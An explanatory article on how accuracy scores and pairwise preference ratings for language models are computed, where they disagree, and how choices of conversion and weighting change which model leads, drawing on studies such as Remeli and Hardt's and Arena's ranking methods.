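# Combining preference-based and correctness-based metrics into a single capability claim

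## How accuracy scores and win rates are made, and why their scales differ

A language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Developers, academics and testing companies score these models in two ways. Correctness metrics count the answers that match a known correct answer, such as the solution to an equation. Preference metrics record which of two outputs for the same prompt a person or a second language model picks as better. Correctness is reported as a percentage and preference usually as a chess-style rating, and several organisations merge the two into one number to measure how capable a model is.

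An accuracy score or win rate supports a capability claim, which is a statement about what a model can do, or how well, beyond the items in the test. Suppose a model solves 820 of 1,000 school algebra problems. "The model solved 82% of these problems" describes only the test result. "The model can solve about four in five school algebra problems" is a capability claim because it also covers problems outside the test. "The model explains algebra better than its rival" is also a capability claim, but it can't be checked against an answer key.

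### Accuracy

Accuracy needs ground truth, meaning an answer or outcome that does not depend on what raters like. The tester marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and accuracy is the mean of those marks, written as a percentage. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the standard error (the typical size of the error that comes from having asked these questions and not others) is

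√(p(1 − p) / n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies the formula by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. Anyone who makes a capability claim has to assume the same thing. The standard error for the algebra test is 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 79.6% to 84.4%.

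The formula gives too small a standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

A comparison of two models' scores includes the error in each. With 2,500 questions and accuracies near 80%, a lead must exceed about 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, similarly warns about 2-point gaps on tests of a few thousand items. Small tests require much larger leads. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that two models with accuracies around 50% need to differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Part of the noise comes from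 the choice of problems and part from the model, which may answer the same problem differently on a second try. If the tester compares the two models problem by problem and averages over repeated answers, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

Accuracy runs from 0%, where the model got nothing right, to 100%, where it got everything right, and these limits don't move when a competitor releases a better model. Blind guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so the practical floor can be higher. Near the upper limit, the best models can become hard to compare. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the scores of its best models are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They found that 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated.

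Accuracy also ignores differences between correct answers. A tidy four-line proof and a rambling one that succeeds after two false starts both score 1. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder questions. The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and kept only the correct solutions. A language model then compared solutions by the next half-year's models, in pairs, with solutions by older models of known ability. Predictions from these comparisons had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that assumed every new model was as good as the average older one, since perfect scores give no way to tell the models apart. Grading each solution on its own did not reliably beat that baseline. The comparisons also underrated the first reasoning models of early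 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer, when the judges had only models from late 2024 as a reference.

### Collecting comparisons

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. People find this easier than giving marks. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) asked some people to estimate the distances between pairs of cities and others to pick the longer of two distances. When the researchers converted the estimates into an order, they were wrong 46% of the time. The direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and took 84 seconds per task, compared with 305 for the estimates. However, each comparison yields a single bit of information, so the tester needs many of them and a statistical model to turn them into scores.

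On Arena, the best-known pairwise leaderboard, visitors write their own prompts. Other evaluations use a fixed list. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), for example, compares translations of 70 passages, 34 from English into Japanese and 36 from Japanese into English, chosen for known translation difficulties such as levels of politeness.

If every model is compared with every other, the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. Lin and Lensenmayer instead compare each new model with the same 20 older ones, which range from very weak to very strong. Each new model therefore needs 70 × 20 = 1,400 judgments, which cost about $7 in total.

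The price is that low because the judge is a language model. A model judge needs written instructions, which define what "better" means. The instructions in JP-TL-Bench list eight qualities, including accuracy, naturalness and tone. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), the judge scores both outputs from 1 to 10 on six criteria (adherence, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency), and the average difference determines the verdict. Such a preference score already includes some correctness, at a weight chosen by whoever wrote the instructions, so averaging it with an accuracy score counts correctness twice.

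Model judges are also influenced by things unrelated to quality, especially the order in which they see the two outputs. The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the outputs swapped the second time. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores each verdict from +2 (the output in first place is much better) to −2 (the output in second place is much better). If q is the judge's preference for output X over its rival, and b is its bias toward the output in first place, the verdict is q + b when X comes first and −q + b when X comes second. Half the difference between the two verdicts is therefore q, and half their sum is b. For example, if the verdict is +2 when X comes first and 0 after the swap, q and b are both 1, so position accounts for half of the first score.

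Position bias varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports it for 21 judges, as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that went to one position. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002, while the small Qwen 3 8B had 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave contradictory verdicts before and after the swap. In 794 of them, it picked whichever output came second both times. However, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it covers. The problem may therefore be fading for the newest judges, but anyone using an older or cheaper one still has to check for it.

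Swapping the order of the outputs doesn't remove biases triggered by the outputs themselves. The 2026 judges without position bias still favoured longer answers, and their accuracy was 94 to 98% on fact-related prompts but 72 to 80% on the paper's alignment prompts. Some judges also prefer outputs from their own model family, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) diagnoses as a separate problem from position bias. *OSCAR* (2026) proposes a rating model with terms for each judge's reaction to position, length and its own family. It also warns that even after the standard remedy of averaging over both orders, position bias can make a judge look less able to tell good outputs from bad than it is.

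Some comparisons have no winner. Arena's voters can choose either output, a tie, or "both bad". Analysts commonly count a tie as half a win for each side. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) follows that rule but leaves out the "both bad" votes. This discards the only one of the four answers that bears on absolute quality. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* also records a tie when a model judge's verdict changes after the order of the outputs is swapped. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) keeps unstable cases out of the ratings and lists them separately, because an average would hide them.

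Counting a tie as half a win is a rough fix. Older statistical models by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson give ties their own probability, which rises as two competitors get closer in strength. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried both on Arena's votes and found errors above 10% for ties, apparently because a single tie parameter cannot fit every pair of models. Their version lets the tendency to tie vary by pair. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, also found that rankings take many more comparisons to settle when ties are frequent.

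### From votes to ratings

The simplest summary of the votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against stated opponents. A model can improve it by meeting weaker opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each competitor one strength, s, and assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adding a constant turns them into Elo points, R, the unit familiar from chess. In that unit the formula reads

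P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, a 200-point lead means 76%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

The word "Elo" causes some confusion. The chess system updates ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Arena uses only Elo's scoring range and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, assuming that the language models do not change between votes. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent rankings among the problems of applying Elo to language models.

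In an example with three models, each pair is compared 300 times. A wins 180 comparisons against B, loses 80 and ties 40, which makes the score 200 to 100 when each tie counts as half a win for both. B beats C by 200 to 100, and A beats C by 240 to 60. If w stands for e^s, the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that A beats B becomes w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Values of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduce all three results, giving 4/6 for A against B, 2/3 for B against C and 4/5 for A against C. Each doubling of w adds 400 × log10(2), or about 120 Elo points. If the analyst makes C the anchor by setting its rating to 1000 by hand, B gets 1120 and A gets 1241.

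### What a rating depends on

The 1000 in that example is a convention. Setting C to 0 or 5000 would give the same predicted win rates, because votes measure only differences between models. Ratings have no natural zero, so a model rated 1241 is not "24% better" than one rated 1000, just as 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C.

The rating scale also has no ends. If A had won all 600 of its comparisons, no finite strength would have been high enough, because a larger one would always have fitted the votes slightly better. The rule in *What Proves You Wrong* for this case is to report the order of the models and treat the size of the gaps as meaningless. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), who work on image quality, advise in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* comparing only things that are similar enough for observers to disagree about them. Accuracy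 doesn't have this problem, because a perfect test score is an ordinary number that can be averaged.

The gap between A and B depends on the other models in the pool because real votes don't fit the formula exactly. If A and C in the example had split their 300 comparisons evenly, A's lead over B would fall from 120 points to 39, even with the same votes between A and B. Fleisig and colleagues show that a dishonest developer could exploit this by casting votes on other models or by adding copies of an unrelated model to the pool. Prompts matter as much as opponents. In JP-TL-Bench, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scores 4.52 out of 10 when it translates into English and 1.40 when it translates into Japanese, so its overall rating depends partly on how many passages of each kind are included. Lin and Lensenmayer's fixed list of opponents stops the scores from drifting as new models arrive, which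 makes them comparable with one another, but it does not give the scale a true zero point.

A model's rating can also rise without the model solving anything new. Suppose two models both fail a hard programming task, so both score zero on accuracy, but one lays out its answer clearly and gives a sensible account of what it tried. Voters who prefer that answer raise the model's rating, and they are right to, because they were asked which output is better.

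Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of the outputs in a text-generation test. Metrics that measure the distance from a correct text ranked the damaged models near the bottom, but the Bradley–Terry ranking hardly changed, because a lost comparison counts the same whether the output was slightly worse or gibberish.

### When one line does not fit

Bradley–Terry places all models on a single scale, which makes preferences transitive. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats B. The altered example breaks this rule, because A beat B two times in three, B beat C two times in three, and A only drew with C. The fitted ratings give A an expected win rate of 61% against C, compared with 50% in the votes, and 56% against B, compared with 67% in the votes. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk attribute such patterns to things that have more than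 one aspect, with a different aspect deciding each comparison. With language models, correctness might decide between A and B, where one of them is plainly wrong, and style between A and C, where both are right.

Xu and colleagues looked for non-transitive preferences in AlpacaEval, which ranks models by their win rate against one baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models were inconsistent on 4 to 8% of the instructions, most often when the three were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they were inconsistent on 21 to 23%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other and combining the results with a Bradley–Terry fit raised the rank correlation with Arena slightly, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

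If the inconsistency is real, more data will not remove the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether language models' inconsistent choices are noise around a single ranking and rejects that explanation for every combination of model and dataset in the study. Several orderings together predict the choices better than one. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) notes that when the results contain many short cycles, a Bradley–Terry fit still forces them into a single order, which may be unstable or distorted.

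Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, instead choose a score that makes sense whether or not the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, and estimate it directly. One such score is a model's average chance of winning against all the others. Another is the share of time a hypothetical user would spend with each model in the long run if they kept switching between models, more often towards the ones people prefer. Both scores still give one number per model, and that number would change with a different set of opponents.

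### Setting the exchange rate

To average an accuracy score with a rating, one must first convert the rating into something like a percentage. The conversion determines how many points of accuracy a given Elo lead counts for, and it can decide which model gets the highest average.

Suppose model A has 70% accuracy and a rating of 1100, and model B has 76% accuracy and a rating of 1000. One natural way to convert the ratings to percentages is to calculate each model's expected win rate against an opponent rated 1000, which gives A 64% and B 50%. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes an index of AI models, uses a different conversion for one of its tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1, which gives A 30% and B 25%.

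| Conversion of Elo points | A: accuracy 70%, Elo 1100 | B: accuracy 76%, Elo 1000 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a 1000-point opponent | (70 + 64) / 2 = 67 | (76 + 50) / 2 = 63 | A |
| (Elo − 500) / 2000 | (70 + 30) / 2 = 50.0 | (76 + 25) / 2 = 50.5 | B |

B leads by 6 points of accuracy. The first conversion makes A's 100-point Elo lead worth 14 points of accuracy, and the second makes it worth 5. Nothing in the votes or the answer key favours one rate over the other. Dividing by 1600 instead of 2000 would make the Elo lead worth 6.25 points and put A ahead again. The win rate is no safer a choice, even if it looks more natural, because it depends on the opponent. Against an opponent rated 1500, A would win 9.1% of comparisons and B 5.3%, and B would have the higher average, 40.7 to 39.5.

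The same choice of scale exists within a single published test. In JP-TL-Bench, GPT-4o won 76% of its comparisons, and Lin and Lensenmayer's conversion of the fitted strengths gives it 9.12 out of 10. Someone averaging its translation quality with an accuracy score could enter either 76 or 91, based on the same judgments. Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the conversion but ignores the size of each lead, so A and B would tie with one first place each.

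## Do rankings from comparisons match rankings from accuracy? Two experiments

A model that is ahead on both accuracy and Elo stays ahead in any weighted average of the two. The exchange rate between accuracy and Elo points can therefore decide which of two models leads only when the two metrics rank them differently. How much the exchange rate matters depends on how often that happens.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked the same models by accuracy and by comparisons. The two rankings nearly matched on four of five benchmarks. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy with rankings by helpfulness and honesty. They found a much weaker match, then reweighted the questions to improve it.

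### Ranking models without the answer key

Remeli and Hardt used five well-known benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Big-Bench Hard, or BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks). MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and part of BBH are multiple-choice, so a model can answer with a single letter, which has no style for a judge to react to. They therefore removed the options and had the models write out their answers. They dropped questions that make no sense without options, such as those that ask for the odd one out.

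For each question, a judge model compared two models' answers without seeing the correct answer. It was told that either answer might be wrong and was asked "which answer are you more confident in that it answers the question correctly?" A Bradley–Terry fit turned the verdicts into ratings. The accuracy ranking came from each benchmark's usual marking, with the options left in for multiple-choice questions, so some of the disagreement between the rankings may come from the difference in format rather than from the judge.

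The main measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, close to 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − τ) / 2. The table below shows the results with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

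| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Pairs of models | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 492 | 12 | 66 | 4 (6%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 126 | 10 | 45 | 4 (8.9%) |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 351 | 26 (7.4%) |
| BBH | 4,583 | 13 | 78 | 6 (7.7%) |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 11 | 55 | 11 (20%) |

On the first four benchmarks, Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' positions in the two rankings, was above 0.9. The paper's abstract gives that figure without mentioning SimpleQA as an exception, although the appendix reports a τ of only 0.56 there, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of 12 of the 55 pairs of models. The ratings also rose roughly in line with accuracy. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, averaged 0.88 over the five benchmarks with gpt-oss-20b and 0.93 with o3, a much stronger OpenAI model.

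On GSM8K and BBH, the judge compared only 20 to 30% of the answer pairs, yet the rankings from its comparisons matched the accuracy rankings as well as they did on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Correcting the ratings for answer length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings only slightly.

### When the judge does not know the answers

On four of the benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b was itself in the top half of the models, but on SimpleQA it answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. A tester with no answer key cannot check how good the judge is, and so may well be using a judge this weak.

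Remeli and Hardt compared their method with direct marking, in which the same judge reads one answer at a time and marks it correct or incorrect. On SimpleQA, direct marking put 38.2% of the model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 20% for comparisons. Random ordering would get about half of them wrong. With o3 as the judge, which answers 59.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, direct marking did better, with a τ of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for comparisons. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the two methods' τ values were within 0.04 of each other for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o3.

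Direct marking by a weak judge fails partly because the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that match their own. They also underrate more accurate models. Both errors push the scores of weak and strong models closer together.

In a comparison, the judge doesn't have to decide whether either answer is right. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) found a similar advantage in comparing quality scores. The small model GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of 480 answers, and its scores correlated at only 0.39 with those of GPT-5, the reference model. But when it scored two answers differently, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 73.6% of the time.

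A weak judge's comparisons can still produce a poor ranking. Those made by Microsoft's phi-4, which answers 4.5% of SimpleQA correctly, gave a τ of 0.16, so about 42% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Its direct marking was worse than chance, with a τ of −0.48. It marked most refusals as wrong answers, which lowered the rank of models that decline to answer instead of guessing.

Google's gemma-3-27b-it did better with direct marking (0.67) than with comparisons (0.24), but this was luck. It accepted 91.3% of the attempted answers, and the few it rejected happened to come mostly from the least accurate models. Comparisons beat direct marking for three of the four weak judges on SimpleQA, but only the two gpt-oss models produced rankings much better than chance.

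### Two right answers or two wrong ones

In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the verdict. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models on these comparisons alone, τ fell only from 0.80 to 0.68, which means 16% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The more accurate model still tended to win, even though its answer was no more correct than the other model's.

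Part of the explanation is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo. A model gives its final answer but keeps going, repeating itself or making up further questions and answers in the same format. They used a language model to detect echo, and it found echo in 65% of the BBH answers overall, in none of GPT-4o's, and in 97.8% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Answers with echo were wrong more often, and judges chose them less often.

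To test whether echo itself changes the verdict, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs of BBH answers without echo, appended the question and answer three times to one answer in each pair, and asked o3 to compare them again. Before the change, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A had the repeated text and rose to 81% when B had it, a difference of 52 percentage points.

In 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the difference was only 7 points. The 95% interval runs from 21 points in the same direction to 6 points in the opposite direction, so a moderate effect is possible. But correctness clearly affected the judge's choices more than repetition did.

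The echo result makes the method look less reliable for strong models. Repetition helped the ranking because inaccurate models are the ones that repeat themselves. If every model in the pool stops when it should, as GPT-4o did, the judge has to decide these pairs by some other cue, which may be unrelated to accuracy. Remeli and Hardt tested the effect with only one judge on one benchmark.

When they kept only the pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct, the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell to 3.4% on GSM8K and 3.8% on BBH. However, selecting those answer pairs requires the answer key.

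### How far the result carries

Remeli and Hardt asked their judges, who had no answer key, which answer was more likely to be correct, not which one they preferred. Arena voters can choose an answer for its tone or layout, and their votes correlate only weakly with factual accuracy. Users may even prefer a warmer model that makes more mistakes. The experiment therefore supports using comparisons in place of marking answers against a key when judges look for correctness, but gives much less support to treating ordinary preference ratings as a measure of accuracy.

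The choice of models also made the task easier. When two models were within one point of accuracy, Remeli and Hardt dropped one of them, which excluded 13 to 29% of the models, depending on the benchmark. As a check, they restored the excluded models for GSM8K, which raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82.

That small drop is weak evidence about the close pairs, because they are a small part of the total. The 41 models form 820 pairs. If each of the 14 restored models were nearly tied with one other model, and those 14 pairs were ordered at random, about 7 would be in the wrong order, which would lower τ by less than 0.02.

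On SimpleQA, accuracy counts only the questions a model attempted, and Remeli and Hardt also left unattempted answers out of the comparisons. Claude models declined 36 to 62% of the questions. A model that answered only the questions it was sure of could lead both rankings, so agreement between the rankings is not evidence of how much the model knows.

Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that relative ratings cannot show when every model is bad at a task, and that their results may not extend to open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. They also did not test models trained to win comparisons. A developer who learned what the judge likes could train a model to win more of the 58% of comparisons that correctness doesn't decide, without the model answering any more questions correctly.

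### Reweighting questions to predict preferences

Gutierrez and colleagues went in the opposite direction. Their method, BenchAlign, takes right-or-wrong marks and a preference ranking of the same models, then searches for question weights that make the weighted marks reproduce the ranking.

Let x(i, m) be model i's mark of 1 or 0 on question m. Instead of weighting all questions equally, BenchAlign gives question m its own weight w(m), and the score of model i is

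s(i) = Σ w(m) · x(i, m)

For every pair in which the preference ranking puts model i above model j, the method adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j))))

and a computer searches for the weights with the smallest total penalty. This penalty is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j. The search therefore works like the one that turns votes into ratings, except that each model's strength now has to be a weighted sum of its marks.

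Suppose A answers questions 1 and 2 correctly, and B answers questions 2 and 3 correctly. Both have an accuracy of 67%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2, and the predicted probability that A ranks above B is 65%. Because question 3 has a negative weight, B loses points for answering it correctly. Gutierrez and colleagues deliberately allow negative weights, because a question that less preferred models tend to get right helps predict the ranking. But the resulting number predicts preference, so it would be wrong to report it as a share of correct answers.

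The accuracy data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results, and after filtering covered 4,364 models and 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. Gutierrez and colleagues got the preferences from reward models, which are language models trained on preference data to score responses, rather than from people who compared these models. The reward models scored every model's responses to IFEval, a sixth benchmark, which tests whether models follow instructions. The training data for helpfulness came from human raters, but the data for honesty came from GPT-4's judgments, so the honesty ranking is based on a reward model's approximation of those judgments.

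Gutierrez and colleagues compared BenchAlign with plain accuracy over all the questions, with one task picked at random, and with whichever of the 52 tasks best matched the preferences. They also compared it with metabench and tinyBenchmarks, which choose a small set of questions to predict a full benchmark score.

In the main test, they learned the weights only from smaller models, then applied them to larger ones. The table gives Spearman correlations with the preference ranking for the 142 models with more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The last row is from a separate test on a random tenth of all models. ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA are the reward models.

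| Test models | Preference ranking | Plain accuracy | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 billion | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Over 70 billion | Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Over 70 billion | Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Over 70 billion | Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Random tenth | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

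For helpfulness as scored by ArmoRM, plain accuracy ordered 54% of pairs of large models correctly, little better than chance. BenchAlign ordered 78% correctly. Metabench and tinyBenchmarks performed about as well as plain accuracy, as expected, since they aim to reproduce it.

The improvement depends on the target. With the GPT2 reward model, BenchAlign was hardly better than the best single task. When the target was verbosity, BenchAlign's correlation among the largest models was −0.04, compared with 0.10 for plain accuracy and 0.36 for the best single task.

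Gutierrez and colleagues tried four other reward models, which scored answers to mathematics problems. For one of these, plain accuracy had a correlation of −0.22 with preference scores among models above 13 billion parameters, so the more accurate models tended to get lower scores. BenchAlign raised the correlation to 0.26.

The weights are also hard to interpret. In one test, Gutierrez and colleagues used accuracy on physics questions as the target and six unrelated or loosely related tasks as inputs. The highest weights went to items such as writing a rap without certain words and working out where a teacher would look for a lost gradebook, while several geometry problems got a weight of about zero. A tester can use such a score to predict a ranking but cannot easily say which abilities it measures.

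BenchAlign also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty models or fewer were enough in most settings when the researchers picked the best group with hindsight, but they found no rule for picking it in advance.

It is unclear whether the method would predict human preferences as well as it predicts those of reward models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual comparison of judge models with human raters, found that the five best judges agreed more with one another (κ = 0.46) than with people (κ = 0.28), where κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If reward models share errors in the same way, BenchAlign's weights may partly predict those errors. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that using reward models is a limitation, because the models may not capture how much people's preferences vary.

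### Correlation between metrics and close models

Plain accuracy correlated with the helpfulness ranking at 0.50 across a random tenth of the models, but at only 0.15 across the largest ones. Large models may differ from small ones in several relevant ways, but one would also expect a drop like this from the statistics alone. Other things being equal, a correlation is lower when the sample covers a narrower range.

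Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, made this point about medical instruments. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The correlation between the meters was 0.94, but the small meter could be expected to read anywhere from 80 litres per minute below the large one to 76 above it, a range too wide for clinical use. The correlation was high mainly because the people differed so much. When the group was split by reading, it fell to 0.88 among those below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among the rest.

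They also point out that a correlation stays the same when one of the scales changes. A meter that always showed half the true value would correlate perfectly with a correct meter. So even a correlation of 1 between accuracy and Elo would not establish how many Elo points correspond to a point of accuracy.

Judge models show a similar gap between correlation and agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 of them with human raters. Of the 36 models that had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, only 27 also passed a test of whether they agreed with people about as consistently as people agree with each other.

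The average correlation of 0.88 in Remeli and Hardt's experiment gives a rough estimate of the error in predicting a model's accuracy from its rating. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the rating, the typical error is √(1 − 0.88²) = 0.475 times the standard deviation of the models' accuracies, or 9.5 percentage points if that standard deviation is 20 points. The typical error in predicting the difference between two models' accuracies is √2 times as large, or about 13 points, because it includes both models' errors.

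If the errors are normally distributed, a model whose rating lead corresponds to 40 points of accuracy is almost always the more accurate one. When the lead corresponds to 3 points, the higher-rated model is more accurate only about 59% of the time.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) measured this effect directly for programs that summarise news articles. BERTScore, an automatic metric that compares a summary with one written by a person, had a τ of 0.77 with human judgments across all pairs of programs, but 0.42 across the 20% of pairs with the closest scores.

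The older metric ROUGE counts the words two summaries share. Its τ over all pairs of programs was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another, but 0.08 and 0.0 over pairs within half a point of each other. Researchers reported an average improvement of half a point for new programs. Deutsch and colleagues caution that they had few close pairs and that the human judgments may be too noisy to separate such similar programs.

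Sood found the same difficulty when the judge was a language model. GPT-4.1-nano scored answers from a model and from a deliberately unhelpful alternative. It tied them in only 2 of 20 cases and was right in the other 18. When the alternative was a near-copy of the model, it tied them in 12 of 14 cases and was wrong in the other two.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting new human comparisons between systems whose scores are close, and reporting a metric's correlation separately for small and large score gaps. The same advice applies to a composite score for language models. A high correlation across a whole leaderboard does not justify replacing a missing accuracy score with a rating when the top models are only a few points apart.

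## Arena: fitting one rating to human votes and fact checks

Arena has ranked language models by visitors' votes since 2023. In July 2026 it added a ranking that fits a single rating to the votes and to automated fact checks of the replies. Each fact check enters the Bradley–Terry fit as if it were another vote, so Arena does not have to convert a finished accuracy score into Elo points. How many Elo points a gain in accuracy is worth still depends on a published weight and on a less visible setting called the temperature.

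### How Arena collects votes

In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names and picks new models for the next reply, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the names appear count toward the ranking. Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026. The company also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

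Arena discards some votes before it fits the ratings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter for heavily repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and another for conversations in which the user tries to identify the model, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, a further filter has removed voters whose choices look arbitrary. Arena also gives less weight to common kinds of battle, so that heavily sampled models don't dominate the fit.

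In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary single-model chats that it had turned into battles. These voters favoured the reply on the left, as well as models from the developer of the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit.

### What the votes reward

Arena had already used extra terms of this kind to correct for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, took the difference in length between the two replies and divided it by their combined length. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) get a value of 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33. With length as the only style feature, the formula for a battle becomes

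P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(L) − s(R) + γz)))

Here s(L) and s(R) are the strengths of the left and right models, z is the length difference, and γ is a coefficient fitted along with the strengths. If voters reward length no matter which model wrote the reply, γ accounts for the effect, and the strengths predict how the models would do with replies of equal length. Li and colleagues added similar terms for headers, bold text and lists.

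Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. However, a reply may be long because it shows its reasoning, in which case the correction removes some credit for real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out with their data. Arena publishes its text ranking both with and without style control.

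Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from 11 features of style alone. Given one win and one loss at random, the prediction ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Better models may write longer replies, so Liu repeated the test on pairs of models with similar overall win rates. The figure fell to 58.5%, while predicting from which models were competing gave 53%. This result supports the claim that style has some influence but leaves most of the outcome unexplained. Liu draws the stronger conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

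Surge AI, a company that sells rating data and so has a commercial interest in the dispute, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter preferred a reply with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. Surge argues that voters skim for a couple of seconds, don't check facts, and reward length, formatting and emojis.

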